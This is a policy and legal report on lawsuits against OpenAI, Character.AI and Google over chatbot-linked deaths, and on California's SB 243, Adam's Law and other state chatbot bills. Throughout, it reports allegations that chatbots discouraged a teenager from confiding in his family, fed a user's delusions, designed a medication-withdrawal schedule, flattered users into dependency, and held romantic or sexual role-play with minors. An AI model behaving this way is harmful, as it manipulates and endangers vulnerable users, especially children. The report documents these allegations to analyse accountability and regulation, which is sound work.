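The most important open case is the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. The Raines allege strict liability and negligence, over both the design and the lack of warnings, as well as wrongful death and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* portfolio on the case.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It blamed his "misuse" of the product, noting that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibited bypassing its safeguards. It said he had suicidal thoughts before he started using ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times. It also invoked Section 230.

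The point about terms of use seems weak to me. OpenAI knew that many teenagers used ChatGPT, and a rule in a document few people read offers little protection. The point about the hundred referrals is more serious and may sway a jury. The Raines reply that ChatGPT gave the referral and then continued the conversation. A jury would have to decide whether that counts as reasonable care.

The case then slowed down. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined twelve California cases against OpenAI, including the Raines', into one proceeding in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the move. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over a killing that its lawyers link to ChatGPT. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to them, and until then barred further argument over whether the complaints were legally sound. Coordination avoids contradictory rulings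 and saves money. The Raines may have objected because they had sued more than two months before the next group of families, and coordination meant their case would no longer be ahead of the others.

No trial date is public. The proceeding keeps growing, and some of the newest plaintiffs live abroad. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December 2026, describes Charbel Habib, a father from Rabieh, Lebanon, whose son Mathias died at 15. Habib's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) sued in October and expect the case to join the others. Because OpenAI is based in San Francisco, the city's courts may hear complaints from families in countries with no chatbot law.

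Many of the newer suits have little to do with companionship, and some concern people who never used a chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate says ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Adams never agreed to any terms of use, so OpenAI can't say that she misused ChatGPT. Soelberg's estate is also suing in federal court, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss that case or pause it for the state proceeding, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

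Two sets of cases over mass shootings depend on what OpenAI knew. A widow is suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence will be harder to use against the families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter attacked a school in February 2026. In seven federal suits, they allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but failed to alert the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026).

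Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports another case, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to come off her epilepsy medicine, and that she died. This looks much more like a conventional product case, because it can be understood without a theory of emotional dependency and expert witnesses can say whether the dosing was wrong. Plaintiffs with claims like this one may get a clear ruling on product liability before the bereaved parents of teenagers do.

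### Gavalas v. Google

No ruling had been reported in the Gavalas family's suit against Google by the time of NPR's September review. The suit is over Google's own chatbot, Gemini, whereas Garcia sued Google because of its links to another company. Gavalas was an adult, so his family can't rely on arguments about age checks or parental controls and must persuade a court that the design was dangerous whatever the user's age.

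Google says Gemini referred the user to a crisis hotline. OpenAI says something similar about Adam Raine, and I expect this to become the standard defence. If courts accept it, a company could meet its duty by displaying a phone number. If they don't, they will have to decide what else a chatbot should do when a user is in danger, which judges are not well placed to do.

### Suits by the states

State attorneys general can sue under consumer protection law without a bereaved family as plaintiff. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, was the first of them to sue Character.AI's maker and founders, on 8 January 2026, the day after the news of the families' settlements. Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026) sets out the allegations. Coleman says the company marketed the product as safe for young users while exposing them to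 sexual content and self-harm material, offered bots modelled on characters from Paw Patrol, Bluey and Sesame Street, and collected children's data without their parents' consent. No court had ruled on the claims by early December.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Each sued in its own courts, but they used the same outside lawyers and their complaints share long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings the company claimed for its app. They also accuse it of using sycophancy and simulated emotion to make users dependent.

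A deception case has legal advantages because it is about what the company told the public. Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own advertising, and the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims. The state doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused anyone's death, only that the company misled consumers. The states already used much of this approach against Meta, which settled with them in August 2026.

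Deception claims are limited because a company can fix the problem by changing what it says. It could drop the 12+ rating, add a warning and leave the chatbot as it is. Some of the states' claims go further, including those on children's data. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is unrelated to companionship. Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims, so their rulings may well conflict.

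### Records, money and pressure

The suits have made some information public, and legislators would have had far less to quote without them. But the full record usually stays private. OpenAI filed Adam's transcripts under seal, and Garcia settled without having seen her son's last messages.

Lawsuits sometimes give lawyers information that the public doesn't get. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs within days. A court can act quickly when someone asks for a specific step instead of damages. The order helped her but set no rule for other stalking cases.

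It is less clear whether the lawsuits have made harm expensive for companies. Only the five families and the defendants know the settlement amounts, so nobody else can tell whether they were large enough to change how a company designs its product. Kentucky has publicly demanded $2,000 for each wilful violation, which would come to $20 million for 10,000 violations. But nobody knows yet whether a court would count violations by child, conversation or advertisement.

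Damages and fines only deter a company that can pay them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and bankruptcy pauses most private suits against a company. States can usually go on enforcing their laws, but they must join the other creditors to collect any money. Founders and backers with more assets then become more important as defendants, which is another reason to regret that nobody tested Google's liability in court.

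The pressure on companies is easier to see, although it came from several directions at once. Character.AI banned open-ended chats for under-18s as lawsuits mounted and the Federal Trade Commission investigated. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about helping people in distress. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), by the large law firm Arnold & Porter, advises AI companies on these suits, which suggests that companies take the risk seriously.

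The best evidence of the lawsuits' influence comes from the states. The Illinois attorney general's office says that several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful-death suit, which matches the description of Garcia's case, and found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The suit ended in a confidential settlement, but that couldn't close the public investigation the suit had started. I think this investigation is the most valuable result of the litigation so far, and it was set off by one family and two small legal organisations.

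*Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect users in any sale. They are concerned that a buyer could lift Character.AI's limits on minors' access because the company adopted them voluntarily. The states would have less to worry about if a court had ordered the limits, or if the families' settlements had made them public and binding on a new owner.

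The chat logs are now an asset in the bankruptcy. In late November, state attorneys general moved to stop Character.AI from auctioning the logs, which officials say include explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat histories*). The company is trying to sell messages that the children's own parents might have to go to court to read.

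### Which ruling would settle the product question

The San Francisco judge in the coordinated cases will eventually have to rule on whether ChatGPT counts as a product under California law. That ruling wouldn't bind anyone outside the proceeding, so *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) is premature in calling the proceeding the case that will rewrite AI law in product liability. Murphy named California's First Appellate District as the court that would review the ruling. A published opinion from that court would bind trial courts throughout the state, unless another California appeal court disagreed or the state's supreme court stepped in.

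Other states could still decide differently, since product liability is mostly state law. But the First Amendment applies in every state, so the US Supreme Court could settle the free speech question nationally. The Florida State University case may produce an early ruling on that question. The widow has told the federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to protect its conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

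I doubt that any court will explicitly call a chatbot's output a product. Conway avoided doing so by treating the app as the product and leaving the question of its output for later. A judge in San Francisco could do the same, or could follow Kuhl and let the families proceed on negligence alone. Legislators can also let people sue without proving that a chatbot is a product, as a California statute already does for some chatbot failures.

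## From SB 243 to Adam's Law: what families changed in California's rules

SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, already lets people in California sue over some chatbot failures. Eleven months later he signed Adam's Law, which sets much longer rules for chatbots that children use and repeals part of SB 243. The drafts of both are public, and many of the groups that wanted changes put their requests in writing, so it is fairly easy to see which requests the legislature granted but much harder to tell who persuaded it.

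### What the legislature cut from SB 243

Garcia appeared with Senator Steve Padilla at a press conference for SB 243 and testified for it at several hearings. Padilla's office, in *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*, gave Sewell's death as a reason for the bill but linked no particular provision to what she said.

The July 2025 version of SB 243 was stricter than the one Newsom signed. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to keep gamblers playing. Operators also had to count how often users or chatbots brought up suicidal thoughts and report the figures to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Outside auditors would regularly check operators' systems, and operators would publish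 a summary of the findings.

Legislators narrowed the bill on 4 September 2025, shortly after the Raines sued OpenAI. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the amendments replaced outside audits with self-reporting by operators and exempted smart speakers and many video-game bots. Operators would have to send reminders every three hours only to users they knew were minors, and would have to tell other users that they were talking to a bot only if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

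The rule on unpredictable rewards is also missing from the final law, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). The reporting rule survived but lost most of its value. From July 2027, operators will report how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. An operator would report zero if its chatbot missed every warning sign, but also if its users never mentioned suicide.

Three days after the amendments, Tech Oversight (2025), which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, wrote to Padilla to withdraw its support. It said the new text could give parents "a false sense of protection". The state's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew too, according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). CalMatters (2025) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had opposed SB 243, ended up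 supporting it because the amended bill avoided what the group called "an overbroad ban on AI products".

The technology industry almost certainly got the audits removed. In a 2026 letter quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the technology trade association TechNet wrote that the legislature had dropped them "following industry engagement" over their cost and the risk to trade secrets.

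SB 243 requires a crisis protocol for users of every age and lets people injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But its rule on sexual content covers only explicit images and direct statements that a minor should engage in sexual conduct. Garcia's complaint was about sexual role-play in text, so the law she testified for would have missed much of what she described. The chat logs of Juliana Peralta, Cynthia Montoya's daughter, also contained text.

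### AB 1064, the veto and the ballot measures

AB 1064 addressed chatbot conduct that SB 243 mostly did not cover, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with a child. More than two dozen organisations supported it, including the Tech Justice Law Project, which had helped bring Garcia's lawsuit. Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* says that late amendments cut the bill's cost and limited it to companion chatbots.

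Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243. Garcia had testified for both bills, but the industry group CCIA supported SB 243 and led the opposition to AB 1064. This suggests that a parent's testimony was not enough to get a bill signed when the industry still opposed it. It doesn't prove that lobbying decided the matter, since Newsom's concern that the bill might ban chatbots for minors was a serious one.

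Common Sense Media and OpenAI then each proposed a ballot measure, and in January 2026 they merged the two. The merged measure alarmed other child-safety groups, partly because California's legislature usually can't amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it. OpenAI would therefore have helped write rules that legislators couldn't easily fix. In March 2026 a coalition published an open letter titled "Oppose OpenAI Writing Its Own Regulations in California". Children Now, a children's advocacy group, said the measure had "numerous loopholes, partial protections" and weak enforcement.

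The two sponsors abandoned their measure, but the committee's staff noted that its framework of age checks, risk assessments, content limits, privacy rules, audits and enforcement was the starting point for SB 1119, which became Adam's Law. The bill's authors say its list of things a chatbot may not do builds on AB 1064, which had been vetoed. OpenAI had co-sponsored the abandoned measure, and Adam's parents were suing the company at the time.

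### Eight provisions, before and after

SB 1119 began as a single sentence declaring that the legislature intended to do something about chatbots and children. CalMatters (2026) publishes every later version. In the table below, the second column records the complaints and specific requests that families made to legislators or in lawsuits. The third column gives the text of 25 June 2026, which the Assembly committee considered on 1 July, and the last column gives the statute as Newsom signed it on 10 September.

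| Provision | What families said | Text of 25 June 2026 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to parents | Raine: OpenAI's systems flag self-harm, but the company doesn't tell parents | Notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the child is at substantial risk of harm | If a threat is imminent, either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a helpline. After a death or serious self-harm, notify a parent if practicable |
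| Chat records | Garcia: the company won't release her son's last messages | By default, delete children's chats within 48 hours | Keep chats that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of self-harm, for at least three years after certain events |
| Simulated romance | Garcia: bots posed as her son's romantic partners | No specific rule, though the bill bars obscene material | Reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from showing or simulating romantic interest in a child |
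| Turning a child away from adults | Raine: ChatGPT discouraged Adam from letting his family see his distress | Prevent a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult | The same, but through "reasonable measures". Also covers encouraging a child to hide their use |
| Time limits | Raine: ChatGPT gave hotline details, then carried on | One hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings |
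| Flattery | Families' lawyers: sycophancy makes users dependent | Prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies | Reasonable measures against excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context |
| Audits | Jane Doe: independent certification before release | Every year, with the full report going to the attorney general | Every two years, with the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots. The attorney general gets a summary. Smaller companies are exempt until 2032 |
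| Penalties | Raine: real penalties | Up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, plus punitive damages. Families can sue over any violation that causes actual harm | The same civil penalties, without punitive damages. Families can sue only over certain safeguards |

Between June and September the list of barred conduct grew from ten items to fourteen, while most of the means of enforcing it got weaker. An intermediate draft was tougher than both the June and September versions on several points, but legislators cut it back before the final vote on 31 August.

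### Companies can choose whether to tell parents

Adam's Law is looser about alerting parents than many descriptions suggest. Many of them suggest that companies have to alert parents when a child is in danger. *A Victory for Children*, the bill authors' own announcement from Senator Steve Padilla's office, lists notice to a parent where there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, which is also stricter than the statute.

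Under section 21812(d), an operator that allows children must refer a child in crisis to a service such as a suicide hotline. If the operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must also take at least one of two steps. It can notify a parent, if the child's account is linked to the parent's and the notice wouldn't put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can connect the child directly to 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent. An operator that provides the direct connection can therefore meet this duty without telling a parent.

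Section 21812.5 separately requires an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed to notify a parent, if that is practicable and it hasn't already done so. This applies whether or not the accounts are linked. It is the only notice that a company can't replace with a helpline, and it comes after the harm has happened.

Earlier drafts were stricter. The March text gave operators 24 hours to notify a linked parent of a substantial risk, and later drafts cut this to 12. The draft that followed the June text required notice if the operator "knows or should know" that a child had talked about suicide or self-harm. Under that wording, a company that ignored obvious signs would have broken the law. Under the enacted wording, a company's duties depend on what it determines itself, so one that looks less carefully may have fewer.

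Adam's parents had no linked account, because ChatGPT had no parental controls when he began using it. Even if OpenAI had decided that the threat was imminent, it could have met the enacted rule by offering him a direct line to 988. That is more than displaying a phone number, but the rule doesn't require the chatbot to end the conversation.

There are good reasons not to make notice automatic. Some children are in danger from a parent, others might stop confiding in anyone if they expected a message home, and a helpline can respond at once. But these reasons support exceptions to a duty to notify parents more than they support letting the company choose. The law already has an exception for notice that would put the child at risk, so legislators could have required both steps and kept that exception.

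### From deleting the evidence to keeping some of it

The June draft would have made cases like the Raines' much harder to bring. It would have put children's accounts in an "ephemeral mode" by default, permanently deleting conversations from the company's systems within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot keep a memory. This would have protected privacy and addressed the families' complaint about memory, but it would also have destroyed the only full record of what a chatbot had told a child, often before anyone knew there was a reason to look.

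The next draft went far in the opposite direction, requiring operators to keep every child's conversations for as long as the chatbot was in use, plus ten years. If a child died or seriously self-harmed, the operator would have had 12 hours to review the conversations, tell a parent where possible, and report to local authorities and the attorney general. The same would have applied if a child's conversations suggested a risk of self-harm and the account then became inactive.

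The enacted section 21812.5 drops the review, the reports to officials and the rule about inactive accounts. Operators keep only conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of self-harm, for at least three years. This is a sensible compromise between parents whose child has died and the many children who would rather their chats weren't stored, but the drafting has three weaknesses.

An operator must keep records once it "has provided notice" under the rule on imminent threats, or once it knows of a death or serious self-harm. An operator that offers the helpline instead has arguably not provided notice. If so, it could decide that a child was in imminent danger, connect the child to 988 and delete the conversation.

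The wording on a company's knowledge is also unclear. It refers to an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot", which could mean either that the company learned of the harm from the conversations or that the conversations led to the harm. On the second reading, a company that denies its chatbot played any part, as OpenAI does in Adam's case, could argue that the duty never applied.

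Finally, the law's private right of action doesn't cover section 21812.5. If a company deletes the records or fails to tell a parent about a death, public prosecutors can seek penalties, but the family can't sue under this law. The section also doesn't give parents a new right to read the chats, though they can still make a request under California's existing privacy law. Character.AI refused to give Garcia her son's last messages, claiming they were trade secrets, and nothing in the section overrides that claim.

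### Which provisions can be traced to families

The strongest evidence of the families' influence concerns which products the law covers. Padilla cited Adam's death when he urged legislators to keep general-purpose chatbots in SB 243. The bill already included them, so the family's evidence protected the existing definition. Adam's Law uses the same definition.

The rule on romance can also be traced through the record, but to advocacy groups. The June text had no such rule. Parent Collective, an advocacy group, and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego offered their support if the authors borrowed from a New York bill based on AB 1064. The institute had opposed SB 1119 outright in April. The committee's staff suggested borrowing from the New York bill to meet requests for a clear ban on simulated intimacy, affection or friendship. The next draft barred chatbots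 from simulating romantic interest in a child or expressing emotional attachment to one. The final text kept the first ban and dropped the second. A chatbot can still act as a child's friend, but operators must take reasonable measures to prevent claims that it has feelings.

Adam's Law turns chatbot memory off by default. Chatbots may have it on for users aged 16 and 17 if the operator has controls against "degradation" of its safety measures, which could include limits on long conversations. Adam was 16, so this exception would have covered him. Its wording closely follows OpenAI's admission, after the Raines sued, that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Padilla, who co-authored the law, quoted that admission to legislators in 2025, but there is no public document showing that it led to the wording.

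Most of the other provisions only resemble what families said. Committee staff traced the June ban on sycophancy to the definition of a dark pattern (a design that manipulates users) in California's privacy law. They retold the stories of Adam and of Jane Doe's son at length as evidence that the state needed a law, but credited the wording to other laws and bills.

Parents may also have influenced the text indirectly. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and listed conversations that parents had reported, including bots telling children to hide a relationship from their parents. Committee staff quoted the letter in their analysis of the June text. The enacted law covers encouraging a child to conceal their use of a chatbot, which the June text did not cover.

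The Raines clearly affected the bill's prospects. Maria Raine testified for it, the law carries her son's name, and it passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4. Newsom, who had vetoed AB 1064 a year earlier, signed this bill even though it barred a longer list of conduct. OpenAI had changed its position in the meantime, and the attorneys general had written their letter, so the family was not the only influence. The evidence fits the view that families did more to get a law passed than to decide what it would say. In the lawmakers' announcement, the Raines called it "a serious and much needed step forward" but did not say that it would have saved Adam.

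### What the companies won and lost

OpenAI's influence is hard to measure, because its talks with the bill's authors were private. Forlini reports that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, worked directly with Padilla and the other two authors, Assemblymembers Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. OpenAI told them that, unlike social media, ChatGPT has no endless scroll, and that most teenagers use it for specific projects. Someone familiar with the talks described moments of "intense negotiation" but couldn't say which points caused them. O'Leary later said the company was happy to support the bill.

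The trade associations' influence is easier to trace because committee staff summarised their objections on 1 July. Their biggest gains were on liability. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that prosecutors could win punitive damages without proving harm, and that every missed notice would count as a separate violation. Both rules were removed. The law still sets penalties for each violation and each affected child, so courts will have to decide whether a hundred harmful messages to one child count as one violation or a hundred.

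Families also lost the ability to seek punitive damages. They now have to show actual harm, which means more than $1,000 if the harm is financial and "serious emotional distress" if it is emotional. They can't use a breach of Adam's Law as the basis for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which the Raines rely on in their own suit. Families can still sue over the main safeguards, a right TechNet had objected to.

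The Chamber's coalition wanted the legislature, not the attorney general, to set the audit rules. The final text sets them and removes the attorney general's power to write regulations. Audits went from every year to every two years, but Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted the bill to cover adults too, had also asked for that. Startups had complained about the cost, and companies with revenue below $500 million are now exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most apps built solely for companionship.

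The attorney general can see a full audit report only on request and "for cause", and the report stays confidential. The public gets a high-level summary. The next-to-last draft would have required companies to post the report itself, with trade secrets and personal details removed, and would have let researchers apply for access to audit data.

Other changes suit general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT. TechNet had argued that rules designed for companions would also restrict a 17-year-old using an assistant for schoolwork. The final text includes the memory exception for older teenagers and drops an earlier ban on children giving a chatbot standing instructions about their preferences. Companies must also assess the risks of their chatbots before releasing a new one or substantially changing an old one, rather than every year, so a product already on the market needs no assessment until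 it changes substantially.

The final text also omits the previous draft's duty of care, which required operators to ensure that their chatbots posed no "unreasonable risk" of harm to a minor. This may be the most important cut, because a general duty would have covered failures that nobody had thought to list. The public record doesn't show who asked for the removal.

The associations lost on the time limits, which TechNet had specifically opposed, and on notifications. The June draft turned notifications off only at night and during school hours, but the law turns them off altogether unless a parent changes the setting. The Chamber's coalition said companies couldn't interpret "severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child", but the phrase is still in the law.

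The final wording on flattery was a compromise. The coalition had called the June definition subjective and asked for a list of specific conduct. It got a list, but the list also covers encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The new wording may even be easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove that the purpose of the flattery was to keep a child talking. The phrase "disproportionate to the context" is still vague. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the June wording might violate the First Amendment, and a court may yet hear the same argument about the new wording.

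Anthropic's exemption is narrower than press reports suggest. An operator that bars children escapes most of the law, but it still has to determine users' ages and publish how it does so. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law relies first on an age signal from the user's device. When that signal can't establish an age, as often happens in a web browser, the standard comes from rules the attorney general is writing for social media. The proposed rules reject both self-declared ages and age limits in a company's terms of service. If they become final unchanged, Anthropic can't rely on the age limit in its terms.

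Adam's Law improves most on SB 243 in how it handles users' ages. SB 243's special duties to minors applied only if the operator knew that the user was a minor, which gave companies a reason not to find out. Operators now have to determine a user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

### A six-month gap in 2027

SB 243 required operators to tell known minors that they were talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct sexual encouragement. Adam's Law repeals all three requirements. Eichen and Leong say the new law, including the repeal, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its stricter replacements don't start until 1 July 2027.

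The old protections would therefore end six months before the new ones began. The requirement to determine ages is not delayed, so from January a company could know from a phone's age signal that a user was 12 and, under these two laws, owe that child almost nothing more than it owes an adult.

The six-month gap between the old rules and most of the new ones looks like an accident, and nobody appears to have asked for it. TechNet had complained that SB 243 and SB 1119 would impose different standards for the same reminders, and committee staff suggested aligning them. The next draft repealed the older rules but kept a July start date for most of the new ones.

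Another of Padilla's bills, SB 300, might close the gap. The California Senate Judiciary Committee says it would expand SB 243 by changing when an operator's duties apply. An Assembly committee passed it on 13 August 2026, moving it towards a vote of the full Assembly (California Senate, 2026). When two California laws amend the same section in the same year, the later one normally prevails. SB 300 would therefore probably restore the protections if it became law after Adam's Law. Otherwise, the gap would remain.

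SB 243 will continue to require a crisis protocol for every user, a notice where someone might mistake the chatbot for a person, and a warning that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. Families can still sue over breaches of those rules and under ordinary negligence law. But SB 243's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation will no longer cover the three repealed duties, and families suing under their replacements, which begin in July, will have to prove actual harm.

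## Bills in other states and in Congress, and who drafted them

By November 2026, state legislators had introduced about 126 chatbot bills that year in 37 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Many borrowed from SB 243. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with companion chatbot laws on 1 September. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force and the other nine start in 2027, so there is hardly any evidence yet of how they work.

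The laws overlap, but some do much more for a child than others. In a hypothetical case, a 14-year-old has spent weeks in a role-play romance with a chatbot, and one evening he tells it he wants to die.

### Disclosure and crisis protocols

All twelve laws require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to refer anyone who mentions suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. New York's first chatbot law, from 2025, and Rhode Island's law do little more than that. Under the New York law, the boy would see a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, according to the August edition of the tracker, by Gluck and Fryc (2026). When he mentioned suicide, the chatbot would have to point him to help. The law would treat an adult the same way. The company wouldn't have to find out that the boy was 14, and the chatbot could continue the romance with him.

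Washington's HB 2225 makes the reminders hourly for minors. It also requires operators to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to users of any age, while several other states protect only minors from such claims.

Oregon's SB 1546 has the most demanding crisis protocol. If a user keeps talking about suicide after the chatbot has given out crisis resources, the operator must intervene further, using "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide how. The rule addresses the failure Matthew Raine described to senators, though that alone doesn't show that his testimony inspired it. Colorado and Georgia also require a plan for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

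### Design duties

Ten of the twelve laws add duties towards minors. Operators usually have to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying in the conversation, and give parents some controls.

Iowa's SF 2417 is one of the less strict versions. It bars chatbots from offering mental-health counselling, producing sexually explicit visual media and encouraging children to take part in sexual acts, according to Biometric Update's *Iowa law puts labeling, AI reminder requirements on conversational chatbots*. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. In News From The States' *Iowa's new AI law*, someone who helped draft the state's 2024 laws on sexual deepfakes calls it a first step that must lead to more.

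Hawaii's SB 3001 requires disclosures, a suicide protocol and protections for minors who hold accounts, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 3078*. Operators will report to the state every year from 2028, and the attorney general can sue them.

New York has one of the strictest laws of this type. The legislature passed S 9051 in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 the law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. These include pretending to be human, building emotional dependency and holding sexually explicit conversations, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

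Under this law, the operator would first have to check the boy's age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators must offer several methods, at least one of which doesn't need government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. The romance itself would then break the law, whatever the chatbot said when he mentioned suicide. His parents could complain through a new public website, and the attorney general could seek up to $25,000. The penalties can also include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Destroying data would need care, because it might include chat logs that another family needs for its own case.

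### Bans for minors

None of the twelve laws bars minors from every companion chatbot. Connecticut's SB 5 comes closest, forbidding operators to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Its list of harms is longer than other states' and includes offering mental-health services, with narrow exceptions.

In the boy's case, the question would be whether the operator could foresee, before he opened the app, that its chatbot might behave this way with a child. If so, it should never have offered him the chatbot, and a better crisis protocol wouldn't be a defence.

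Trade associations said no language model could pass a similar test in AB 1064, the vetoed California bill. Connecticut's experience will show whether they were right. If ChatGPT is still available to the state's teenagers at the end of 2027 and the state hasn't sued, either the companies have found a way to comply or the state has chosen not to enforce the rule strictly.

### Six similar bills and Google's part in them

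Early in 2026, bills structured much like Oregon's law appeared in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. Transformer found that they differed from Oregon's in three ways. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service. They limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive of them left enforcement to the attorney general alone. They also applied the rules for children in fewer cases, for instance only when a minor holds an account.

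Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the bill's text at a Hawaii hearing in March. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that this was a familiar method, in which lobbyists supply the full text of a bill and then use other groups to suggest that it has local support. In September, NPR reported that Google was drafting chatbot laws around the country.

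Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors responded to Transformer's questions about the exemptions and Google's part in the drafting. Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google, said he hadn't seen a model bill and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

Google has published some of what it wants in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*. It asks for a federal law with evidence-backed guidelines, disclaimers that chatbots aren't sentient, a ban on game-like rewards, and "pause-and-direct" protocols when a user asks about self-harm. The states' bills contain most of this. Google's list omits independent audits and a right for families to sue. Still, if "pause" means that the conversation stops, Google's protocol would help a child like Adam Raine more than many of the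 laws that critics say Google weakened.

Supplying text to legislators is normal, and EPIC also does it with its model bill, but it puts its name on the document. Legislators who receive unsigned wording from a company may pass it on to colleagues who don't know where it came from.

Technology companies also disagreed with each other. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1829-26* lists Google among the supporters of SB 3001, alongside the state's education department and the Transparency Coalition, whose co-founder had criticised the wording on minors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Entertainment Software Association opposed it. Bos (2026), writing for the trade group NetChoice in *Hawaii SB 3001 Testimony in Opposition*, accepted the ideas of disclosure, crisis protocols and limits on explicit content, but objected that the bill went further. Google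 may have backed a moderate bill to head off a stricter one, or because it thought the rules were reasonable, and its public testimony is consistent with both motives.

Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii and Idaho enacted their bills. Arizona's governor vetoed the bill there. Nebraska's bill stalled in committee, but the state enacted chatbot rules through another bill, LB 525.

### What Iowa's exemption leaves out

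Iowa wasn't one of the six states, but its law has a similar exemption. *Senate File 2417* covers a "conversational AI service", which it defines as publicly available AI whose primary purpose is to simulate human conversation. It exempts "a feature within another software application, web interface, or computer program" that doesn't have that primary purpose.

It isn't clear whether the feature or the program around it must lack that purpose. If the program's purpose matters, every chatbot in Instagram is exempt, including the Meta AI assistant and even a chatbot that plays a girlfriend, because people use Instagram mainly for photos and videos. Snapchat's My AI would also be exempt, and Gemini would be exempt inside Gmail but covered in its own app. If the chatbot's own purpose matters, far fewer products are exempt. Companies will argue that the program's purpose is the one that matters.

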